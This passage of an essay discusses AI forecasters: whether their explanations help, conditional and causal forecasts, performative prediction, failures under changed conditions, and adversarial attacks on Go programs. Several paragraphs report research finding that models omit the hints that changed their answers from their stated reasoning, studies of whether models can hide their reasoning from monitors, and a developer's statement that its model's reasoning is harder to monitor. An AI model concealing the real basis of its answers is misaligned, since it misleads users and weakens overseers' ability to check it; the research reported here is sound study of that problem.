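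The explanations didn't make the judges significantly more accurate on any of the five tasks. When estimating how far off a forecast was, the judges chose the right range 41.7% of the time when given the underlying figures and 39.2% when also given an explanation. In a separate test, an explanation written for a different week had about the same effect on their confidence as the correct one, so the presence of the text seems to have mattered more than its content.

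The explanations made the judges less likely to catch forecasts based on wrong inputs. The researchers altered the household's records so that past use looked too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The judges flagged the forecasts as unreliable 30% of the time without explanations and 15% with them. Each explanation described how the model had used the false figures but didn't mention that they were unusual for the season. People may be more likely to notice when a household appears to use hardly any heating in January. But fluent writing may also reassure them more easily, so a test with people is needed before anyone relies on these numbers.

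### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The energy explanations were meant to be faithful, that is, to report what had influenced the model. But they gave false reassurance, because a model can follow its usual process and still produce a bad forecast. Conversely, an unfaithful explanation can help a student with a logic question if its argument is sound.

Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't check the conclusion. A client may trust a forecast of war because its rationale cites troop movements and past crises, which seem a sensible basis for a forecast. If the AI really copied a betting market, or favored the answer the client seemed to want, the rationale is no help in deciding whether to trust the forecast. A client who doesn't know the AI copied the market might also treat the forecast as independent confirmation of the market price.

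Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something in the question and checking whether the stated reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 paper called *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When the hint led the model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. A model that leaves out a hint may still describe other influences correctly, so these figures don't mean that most of its reasoning is false. But a reader who saw only the reasoning would usually have missed the factor that changed the answer.

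Stated reasoning should be more informative when a model can't reach its answer without it, as in a long calculation. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from someone reading their reasoning if the task was hard enough to require writing out the steps. Forecasting may often be different, since the model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* usually gave the same answer without reasoning. In those cases, the written reasons may have played little part in producing the forecast.

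Clients often don't see the model's original reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of it. Their participants were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. They rated an argument for the answer as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it, although a different model had written that argument afterwards, and rated the model's actual reasoning as the least helpful. Kim's team similarly found that many users, especially those who knew little about language models, took ChatGPT's explanations as describing how it had reached its answers. The researchers warned that users have no reliable way to tell whether they do.

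Even developers may be finding it harder to see how their models reason. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor. That statement is about OpenAI's ability to spot unwanted behavior by reading the model's reasoning, and doesn't measure the faithfulness of the model's forecasts. But a client who reads a rationale from a forecaster built on such a model has less information than the developer does.

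This weakens an advantage that Csaszar and colleagues claimed for AI forecasts. They argued that a manager's gut feeling is hard to challenge, whereas a model writes down its reasoning before choosing, so an organisation can inspect and debate it. But the organisation can't assume that correcting the written reasoning would have changed the forecast. A client can partly test whether a stated reason mattered, because an AI forecaster can be asked the same question many times. The client can remove a fact described as decisive in the rationale and ask again several times. If the probability hardly changes, the fact was probably not decisive.

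### Validation or explanation in medicine

Doctors and philosophers have argued in the most depth about whether good results can replace explanations. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) describe a widespread expectation that explanation methods will give patients, doctors and others relevant and accurate information about how a model works. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that people should base their trust on rigorous validation and impact studies rather than on explanations. Validation checks a model's predictions against what happened to patients, and impact studies measure whether decisions improve when doctors and patients use the model.

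One of its main reasons is that people find it hard not to read an explanation as a list of causes. A model may predict a heart attack partly from how often a patient has visited a clinic. Frequent visits are a sign of poor health, but they don't cause heart attacks. A doctor who reads the explanation causally may reject a good prediction because it conflicts with medical knowledge, or too readily accept a bad one because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes. The experiments in which explanations increased agreement with wrong answers support the worry about misplaced trust.

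Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that a concern for outcomes is itself a reason to require explanations in high-risk settings. The usual argument against needing explanations is that only outcomes matter, and the usual reply is that patients have a right to understand and contest decisions about them.

Such an argument can work because patients are affected by what doctors do with a prediction. Suppose an opaque system is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 70% of cases and otherwise rely on their own judgment, which is right 75% of the time. If they are no better than chance at choosing when to follow it, they will be right about 86% of the time overall. With a readable system that is right 88% of the time, they would be right about 87% of the time if they followed it in 95% of cases. Hosanagar's speed-dating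 experiments give some reason to doubt that explanations would increase reliance that much. The LSAT experiment gives better support to Buijsman's side, because the AI's accuracy was the same in every group and the students' own accuracy rose by 24 percentage points when they read its reasons.

Ordinary validation can miss dangerous patterns that a model has learned, as in a well-known case from pneumonia care that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in a 2015 paper. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send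 them home, some would probably have died. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see.

Testing the neural network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because its predictions about asthma would have been correct. An impact study could have exposed it, but only after some patients had received worse care. In this case, reading the interpretable model revealed the problem earlier and more cheaply than any trial could have.

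The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because an impact study can include explanations. Researchers could give some doctors a model's predictions and others the same predictions with explanations, and compare their patients' outcomes. Hospitals that installed Epic's sepsis model had neither good explanations nor good validation, so getting either one is often more urgent than choosing between them.

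Such a study would be much harder to run on forecasts of world events, because a foreign ministry faces few serious crises and can't randomly pick half of them to handle without the AI.

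## What a decision needs besides a probability

Experiments on explanations mostly involve readers who aren't sure whether to believe a forecast. A reader who fully believes a forecast may still need to know more to combine it with their own information or decide what to do.

### Combining a forecast with other information

Ozzie Gooen, who founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, used five tossed coins to show why a user might need to know what a forecaster has seen. In one version of his example, you see three of the coins, two heads and a tail. Each of the other two is equally likely to be heads or tails, so you expect three heads in all. A predictor that has looked at some of the coins then tells you it expects two heads (40%).

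The predictor counts each coin it hasn't seen as half a head. It could therefore have seen only one coin, a tail, or three coins with one head, or all five coins with two heads. The last column of the table assumes it picked its coins at random.

| What the predictor saw | Your best estimate of total heads if you know which coins it saw | Your best estimate if you know only how many |
|---|---|---|
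| One coin, a tail | 3 if you had seen that coin too, otherwise 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Three coins, one head | 2, 2.5 or 3, depending on the coins | 2.5 |
| All five coins, two heads | 2 | 2 |

If the predictor saw only the tail you had already seen, its forecast adds nothing and you should still expect three heads. If it saw all five, you should replace your estimate with its figure. In both cases the forecast is 40% and the predictor is honest and well calibrated.

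You could also solve the problem by telling the predictor which coins you saw, and it would then return a figure you could adopt without an explanation. Clients of an AI forecaster can often do this by adding what they know to the question. But a foreign ministry may refuse to send secret reports to an outside company, and an experienced diplomat may not be able to put everything she knows about a foreign leader into words. The problem doesn't arise when the AI has already read everything the client knows.

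The same difficulty arises with several advisers, such as the analysts who each told a president 70%. If their evidence is independent, the way to combine their forecasts is to work with odds:

combined odds = prior odds × (A's odds / prior odds) × (B's odds / prior odds) × …

If three advisers with independent evidence each say 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3, and the event seemed equally likely to happen or not beforehand, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. That is a chance of about 93%. If all three relied on the same report, the chance is still 70%. The result also depends on how likely the event was beforehand. If events of this kind happen 90% of the time, each adviser who says 70% must have found evidence against this one, and three independent pieces of such evidence reduce the chance to about 14%.

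AI forecasters read much of the same news, and many of them use the same few language models. If three of them agree on 70%, they are probably more like three advisers who read the same report than three who have separate evidence. To judge the overlap, a client needs a list of what each forecaster relied on, but not a full explanation.

### Forecasts, conditions and causes

Choosing what to do also requires some idea of what the choice would change. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use standard notation to separate three quantities that people often confuse:

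- A forecast, P(Y), is the chance that Y happens.
- A conditional forecast, P(Y | X), is the chance of Y in the cases where X happens.
- A causal forecast, P(Y | do(X)), is the chance of Y if someone makes X happen.

Scott Alexander illustrated the difference with an election. In 2025 a voter wants to know whether electing the Democrats in 2026 would hurt the economy, so he asks whether a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if they win. The answer may be yes even if they would do no harm, because tariffs and a war could damage the economy in 2026, turn voters against the Republican president, and keep hurting the economy in 2027.

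An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad in 2026, and the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is bad and a 40% chance if it is good. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 70% after a bad 2026 and 20% after a good one. The correct conditional forecast of a bad economy in 2027 is then 53% if the Democrats win and about 33% if they lose. The causal forecast is 45% either way, because the election result doesn't affect the economy in this example. A more accurate forecaster couldn't help this voter, since 53% and 33% are already the correct answers to the question he asked.

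Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* recounts that in 2024, users of PredictIt and Metaculus expected President Biden to leave the race, and expected the Democrats' chances to improve if he did. But he may have been more likely to withdraw if a strong replacement was ready. If so, pressing him to withdraw without one would have helped the party less than the forecast suggested. He withdrew and the Democrats lost, but nobody can observe how they would have done had he stayed in the race.

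### The Lucas critique

Economists had a similar dispute in the 1970s over the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that these models described how people had behaved under earlier policies, and that people change their behavior when policy changes. For example, high inflation had tended to go with low unemployment. A government might try to keep unemployment low by permanently accepting more inflation, but once firms came to expect the inflation, they would no longer respond to it by hiring more people.

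Fort Knox, where the United States keeps much of its gold, is a popular example. Nobody has ever robbed it, so a model trained on its history would find no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies. The model would correctly forecast no robbery next year, but an official who used it to set the budget might dismiss the guards.

In a passage that Wikipedia quotes, Lucas wrote that his conclusion was of "only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, but that using such models to compare policies was invalid however well they forecast. An AI forecaster builds its track record under the policies that governments choose, so even an excellent record is weak evidence that it can predict the results of a policy nobody has tried. The econometrician David Hendry has added that changes in how people respond to policy are often hard to detect in the data, so a model's forecasts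 may give little warning that its policy advice has become unreliable.

Economists responded to Lucas by modeling what people want and what limits them, to predict how people would behave under new rules. The forecaster has to represent causes to do this, but the user doesn't have to see them. An AI trained on text about bank robbers may have learned that guards deter them, and could give the right answer about Fort Knox without stating a reason. But the user would have no record of similar cases to check that answer against, so a stated reason would at least give them something to judge.

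### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecast can also change what it predicts if enough people act on it, which researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that the effect can make a forecast either wrong or come true. Drivers who hear that a road will be busy may avoid it, so a traffic forecast can make itself wrong, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe in *Performative Prediction* (2023). *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the American property website Zillow, whose house price estimates directly affect sale prices.

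In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people react to them. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied in 1954 that a forecaster can allow for this reaction. As long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast will still be right after people react to it.

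For example, suppose the chance of a traffic jam when the forecaster publishes a probability p is

0.9 − 0.6p.

Without a warning, the chance is 90%. If the forecaster publishes 90%, so many drivers stay away that the chance falls to 36%. If it publishes 56%, the chance is also 56%. A driver who has heard the warning needs the 56% figure, while an official deciding whether to keep paying for warnings also needs the 90% figure. Neither can tell from the number alone whether it includes the effect of the public's reaction.

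Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can learn from a reasonable amount of data to make calibrated forecasts even when the forecasts influence the events they predict. The method works even if people's reactions to the forecasts change abruptly, because the forecaster can choose at random between forecasts. But Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless.

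In an extreme case, depositors believe whatever probability of failure a forecaster publishes for a bank, and react so that the bank fails with exactly that probability. A forecaster who gives every bank a 50% chance of failing is then perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who gives every bank 0% and one who gives every bank 100% both get a perfect score of zero, but no bank fails in the first case and every bank fails in the second. Comparing only the scores would rank these two forecasters equal.

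Real depositors follow forecasts less closely, but people react more to a forecaster they trust. If competition led everyone to use the same AI forecaster, its accuracy scores would partly measure its influence on the events it forecasts.

### What officials ask for

Governments often ask forecasters for more than a single probability can provide. Robert de Neufville thinks decision-makers need to know why an event is likely and to explore many possible courses of action. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Michael Story gives the example of an official who wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it. A tournament can instead score whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date.

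Story nearly always advises organisations against internal prediction markets, even when their leaders are keen, partly because the leaders will get more accurate answers to questions they care less about. When organisations abandon these markets, forecasters tend to blame bureaucracy or officials' indifference to probabilities, an explanation Story finds self-serving.

Story has also recounted a remark by Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser when the Covid-19 pandemic began. Cummings said some of the most useful material he received was a general account of what was going on, rather than forecasts, because it helped officials think about their options. A minister can't learn from a forecast of next month's cases whether closing schools would reduce them, but might learn it from an account of how the virus spreads.

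Story works with the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation whose director used to advise ministers at the British Treasury. In *why forecasting fails decision makers*, the director writes that senior officials often don't know which risks to examine. Developers of AI forecasting tools reported the same problem and said their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. The director thinks officials don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another, and that numbers are useful mainly for exposing disagreements, such as when two people in a meeting discover that their forecasts are 40% apart.

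Both writers have a stake in this, because the Swift Centre offers written comments and answers to conditional questions along with its forecasts. The director still wants forecasters held accountable for their accuracy, since a persuasive account of a crisis can be wrong.

### Asking thousands of questions instead

A defender of unexplained forecasts can reply that these officials lacked the right forecasts, not explanations. Human forecasters were too slow and expensive to answer a separate question about every policy in every circumstance, but an AI can answer thousands. A health minister could ask how many cases to expect with schools open or closed, with or without masks, in a mild winter or a cold one. From enough answers she could work out what drives the epidemic without the AI ever giving her a reason. Chess players learn from engines similarly, by trying different moves and watching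 how the score changes.

Conditional forecasts can also add up to a causal one. In the election example, the voter could ask for the chance of a bad economy in 2027 under each combination of winner and 2026 economy. He would then weight the answers by how likely each kind of 2026 economy was in the first place:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z),

where z stands for the state of the economy in 2026. For either winner the result is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%, and the voter learns that the election makes no difference.

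Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that AI could do this with many more variables. Ten yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, so asking about each of two possible winners would take 2,048 questions. At $8 each, the price of the AI forecast about colds, the answers would cost about $16,000.

The method gives the right answer only if z includes everything important that affects both the election and the later economy. It fails if z includes something that the winner changes, such as business confidence after the election, because holding that constant hides part of the winner's effect. Choosing what belongs in z requires knowing roughly what causes what. The AI could choose by itself, but then the client is again trusting a number without knowing the assumptions behind it.

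At least one company already offers something similar. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use conditional forecasts for circumstances they don't control and a separate "decision" mode for their own choices. That mode forecasts the result of each alternative under explicit assumptions about the intervention. Alexander said there were no studies of how well this kind of method works.

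Mass questioning could also help officials who don't know what to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a method in which experts draw up "conditional trees" to find informative questions about a complex topic, with the risks of AI as its case study. One way to measure how informative an event x would be is the expected improvement in the Brier score from learning whether it happened:

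Σ P(x) (P(Y | x) − P(Y))².

Suppose the chance of war is 30%. It would rise to 50% if peace talks fail and fall to 10% if they succeed, and both outcomes are equally likely. Learning how the talks end would improve the expected score by 0.04. Learning about an event that moves the chance only to 29% or 31% would improve it by 0.0001. An AI could rank thousands of events this way and give the official a short list of things to watch. That list would provide much of what she wanted from an explanation, although it can't include an event that neither she nor the AI thought of.

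### How well AI answers conditional questions

There is still little evidence that AI forecasters can answer conditional questions well. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the concept. The researchers he spoke to in 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AIs were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how AIs compared with the average intelligent person.

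Causal forecasts are even harder to score, because only one version of history happens. So the institute used Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight. Lee and colleagues save a game at turn 60, give the AI a written report on it and ask questions such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To test causal forecasts, they copy the saved game, change one thing and let it continue.

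Lee and colleagues have tried two changes so far, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Each of the nine models in their main comparison forecast the altered games better, on average, when told about the change. The gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 with an added condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, worse than always forecasting 50%. Lee and colleagues infer that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if", but it evidently responded badly. They describe these trials as demonstrations, not a full test.

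Researchers could also replay the same Freeciv position many times and compare a forecast with how often the event happens, which nobody can do with a war. But Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while the Lucas critique concerns people who adapt to a new policy. An AI could therefore forecast the game well and still misjudge how voters or generals would respond to something new.

For now, asking an AI for many forecasts is most promising when a client has a limited set of known options and can check some of the answers. A retailer can ask how sales would change at each of twenty prices, then try three of those prices in a few shops to see whether the AI was right. A government considering a blockade can't test its options this way, so it has a greater need for reasons its own experts can examine.

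### When a probability is enough

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. If carrying it is as bad as losing $1 and getting soaked is as bad as losing $5, taking it makes sense whenever the chance of rain is above one in five. In the 2015 article *Prediction Policy Problems*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues contrasted this with paying for a rain dance during a drought, which makes sense only if dancing causes rain.

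They gave hip and knee replacements as a more serious example. Patients endure months of pain and recovery before they benefit, so someone who will die within the year gains little from the operation, whatever the cause of death. An accurate forecast of survival could help a doctor decide whether to recommend surgery, even if nobody could explain the forecast.

Many financial decisions are similar. A shipowner who insures against the closure of a strait doesn't make the closure more or less likely, and neither does a fund that makes a small bet on it. This may be another reason hedge funds were among the first to buy AI forecasts.

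A minister deciding whether to evacuate an embassy needs more than a single probability of war, because her decision could change it. Evacuation would protect the staff if war came, but it could also make war more likely, since the other side may conclude that her government has given up on talks. She therefore needs to know the chance of war if she evacuates and the chance if she doesn't. Two unexplained probabilities would be enough if she had good grounds to trust them, but a record of ordinary forecasts doesn't provide those grounds.

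## What happens to accuracy when conditions change

A track record can mislead even a buyer who wants only an accurate probability, because conditions may have changed since the forecaster built that record. Competition favors whichever forecaster was most accurate on past cases. If those cases are a poor guide to future ones, competition may select a forecaster that fails when people most need it.

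### Equally good records from different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a way of building models underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test cases like the training data. Developers can't tell these models apart with such tests, so chance largely determines which one they get. The models may behave very differently from one another under new conditions.

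Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. In this model, β is the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D.

Early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. If β is 0.6 and D is 2 days, infections grow by about 10% a day. They grow just as fast if β is 0.15 and D is 20 days, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

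1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD,

which gives 1.5% for the first version and 30% for the second. A health minister would plan very differently for these two epidemics, and a perfect fit to the early cases can't tell her which one she faces.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. They built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic markers. Many markers nearly always occur together, so each model could use a different selection and still predict about equally well for British people. The models' accuracy varied much more for people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order, so knowing which model was best for British people gave little indication of which was best for the others.

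Sometimes the training data are misleading. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The ink predicted cancer in those images, so the most accurate model had to use it. Underspecification is harder to guard against, because even when a good model exists, the developers may end up with a different one. Two copies of a system can differ even if the developers changed only the random numbers that start the training.

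### How rare a break can be and still matter

A small lead in ordinary times can be worth less than a buyer thinks. Suppose forecaster A's Brier score is 0.02 better than B's until a break, meaning a change after which old patterns no longer hold. A then goes on saying 90% and is wrong almost three times in four, for a score of 0.60. B recognises that it knows little, says 50% and scores 0.25. If a share x of all cases comes after a break, A's average lead is

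0.02(1 − x) − 0.35x.

The lead disappears when x is 0.02/0.37, or about 5.4%. If breaks affect more cases than that, B is more accurate overall.

A buyer could easily miss this, because breaks come in clusters. Suppose breaks affect 8% of cases, so that B is better by about 0.01 in the long run. If they affected individual questions at random, a record of 300 questions would include about 24 breaks, and A's weakness would be obvious. But a pandemic or a war changes many things at once. If breaks instead affect whole years, and each year has an 8% chance of being affected, a three-year record has a 78% chance of containing no breaks. In such a record, A appears to be ahead by 0.02, and adding more questions from the same three years would make the buyer more confident in the wrong choice.

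A's developers need not be deceiving anyone, unlike fund managers who appear skilled because they take on a small risk of a large loss. They may sincerely believe in A, since every test they have run supports it. Competition can also make the eventual damage worse, because A's users outperform B's while conditions are stable, and B's seller may go out of business before the change that would have shown B's value.

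### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using the frequency of certain searches to estimate how many Americans had flu. Its developers had compared 50 million search terms with official figures on doctor visits and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates closely tracked the official figures for weeks the developers had held back for testing, and were available one to two weeks sooner.

The model first failed within months, when a new strain of flu spread outside the usual winter season in spring 2009 and Google's estimates were far too low. Google revised the model, which then began to overestimate flu. In a 2014 article in *Science*, David Lazer and colleagues reported that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 they were about twice the official figures. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

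Lazer and colleagues pointed out that the developers had fitted 50 million candidate terms to only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by luck or because they also peaked in winter. The developers had removed terms about high-school basketball for this reason. Lazer and colleagues also suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had altered what people typed. News coverage may also have prompted healthy people to search. In either case, the link between searches and illness had changed, but the model was still based on the old one.

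### Zillow's home buying

The property website Zillow suffered a more expensive failure. In 2018 it began buying houses itself, using software to estimate what each would sell for a few months later. In spring 2021 prices rose faster than Zillow expected, and it made more money than planned. Then the rise slowed, and Zillow found it had paid more for many houses than it could expect to sell them for. In November, after writing down the value of its houses by $304 million in a single quarter, it announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut about 25% of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been much less predictable than the company had assumed.

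Zillow also faced a problem that a test on past sales would not reveal, because its own offers affected which houses it bought. Suppose its estimates are right on average, but half are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If owners know what their houses are worth, they will mostly accept the offers that are too high. Zillow would then overpay by nearly 5% on the houses it buys.

Press reports said Zillow's managers had raised offers to buy houses faster, so the software was only partly to blame for the losses. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, which left it badly exposed when its forecasts were wrong. A rival that used similar software but bought fewer houses would have lost much less.

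### AI weather models and unprecedented weather

Weather forecasting provides the most systematic evidence, because researchers can compare unexplained models with physics-based ones on thousands of extreme events. Hurricane forecasters have adopted AI models largely because they predict storm tracks accurately, but that record of accuracy includes few storms unlike any in the training data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on. They trained five versions of FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every example that contained a major tropical cyclone (Category 3 to 5). When they tested that version on 20 storms that had reached Category 5, it failed to predict them. All five versions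 were about equally accurate on global weather, so a buyer who compared overall scores would have seen little difference between a version that could forecast the worst storms and one that couldn't.

Versions of the model whose training data left out major storms from only one ocean could still forecast Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms in other oceans. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a real disaster. In April 2024 the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the 33 mm maximum for that area in the models' training data. Two of the three AI models they examined predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while the third predicted less than 33 mm. Equally heavy storms of the same type had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere,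 and the researchers concluded that the successful models had learned from those. They found no evidence that the models could predict an unprecedented storm by learning only from weaker ones.

If AI forecasters of world events learn in the same way, they might forecast a country's first coup well, because they have read about coups in other countries. They would be less reliable on events that have never happened anywhere.

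Researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather in general. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted every time in 2020 that the temperature or wind at a location broke the record for that month. They found about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, many of them from the same events. Most of the AI models beat the European physics-based model on ordinary days. On the records, the physics-based model was more accurate at almost every lead time, and the AI models' errors grew steadily with the margin by which a record was broken. The AI models behaved as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data. They also tended to make errors on the same events, so comparing several of them would have given little protection.

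Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that this comparison was unfair. Developers had trained the AI models in Zhang's study to minimize their average squared error, which a model does best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 40°C and a 70% chance of 34°C, such a model should forecast 35.8°C, which looks far too low if the temperature reaches 40°C. The physics-based model simulates one possible future, so it can predict 40°C.

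Wessel and colleagues instead compared newer AI models that forecast a range of possible outcomes with a physics-based system that does the same. In forecasts of 2022 heat records made three days ahead, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 had a 24% better Brier score than the physics-based system. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on the range, were hotter than any outcome the physics-based system had forecast, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

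This is good evidence that the newer models handle record heat well, though it covers only one year and one kind of weather. The result also depends on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. One dataset contained about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and another about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI models' advantage was much less consistent on the first dataset, and the physics-based system had better Brier scores on some records. At weather stations, whose readings none of the AI models had trained on directly, WeatherNext 2 was again ahead, by 10% to 19%.

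The same AI model can forecast some things about tropical cyclones well and others poorly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 predicted the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based system. But both AI models they tested on those storms underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based system stayed closer to the observed strength. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), an earlier AI model, Pangu-Weather, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly. An average over all storms hides that weakness, even though coastal towns most need a warning when a storm turns suddenly.

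### Superhuman Go programs

A superhuman program can fail badly when someone looks for its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by drawing it into serious blunders, even though human amateurs could beat them. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help, and the approach also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

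KataGo's record of wins did not reveal this, because strong opponents had no reason to play that way. Its developer then trained it on such games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attacking programs won 65% of games against a version from December 2023. They won 56% against a version from May 2024, even when that version searched much further before each move. The researchers concluded that the extra training had made attacks harder without removing the weakness.

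A forecaster of wars, unlike a weather forecaster, might face an opponent who tries to mislead it. A government could test its plans on the AI its rival relies on and choose the plan that looks least threatening.

### AI forecasters on AI progress

AI forecasters may be weak at predicting how fast AI will advance. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the top human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of that year. He listed this forecast among the failures.

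Some of the experts he spoke to doubted that anything was wrong. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a single surprise could make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. If a forecaster gives ten independent events a 5% chance each, the chance that all ten happen is less than one in a trillion. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, the chance is one in 20. On this view, forecasters made one large mistake between 2022 and 2026, and their future forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low.

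The correlation explains many misses in one year better than it explains repeated misses over several years. Forecasters could correct their estimates each time AI surprised them. If their next estimate were then equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of underestimating progress four years in a row would be one in 16. That is low enough to be suspicious but far from proof.

Good forecasters generally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the present case. Other experts thought this method might fail for AI, where someone who reasoned from a single big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models, would have done better. They also told Alexander that developers can't fix this by telling a forecasting AI to assume rapid progress, because the AI just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

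People, at least, sometimes forecast well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were also close on most of the other tests, but were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. These forecasts extended existing trends by about a year, which is easier than predicting a breakthrough.

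### The distant future

There is even less evidence about forecasts of the distant future. Researchers can soon score an AI's forecast for next month, but by the time they can score one for 2050, the model that made it will have been out of use for decades. Sempere worries in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that forecasters who practise on short-term questions learn habits that don't work for long-term ones. For example, they learn that things usually change more slowly than people expect, which helps with forecasts for the next few months but may mislead them about the next few decades.

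Evidence on how well people forecast years ahead is mixed. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. But in a later study, experts who forecast slow-moving political changes 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect. That score alone doesn't show that the experts knew which changes to expect, because someone who gave every event a 7.6% chance would also score 0.07 if 7.6% of them happened.

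In an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch said that one of the best forecasters he had worked with expected FutureSearch's system to beat him on ordinary near-term questions. But the forecaster thought he would have a huge advantage in a world that AI had transformed, where forecasting would take more imagination. Schwarz thought AI would eventually be better at that kind of forecasting too, though he admitted that this was hard to test and added that people aren't particularly good at it either.

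### Alexander's treaty

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander overruled two AI forecasters because he judged the question out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the cases on which developers had trained or scored the systems. He had asked about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on what data centers were doing. One forecaster gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%.

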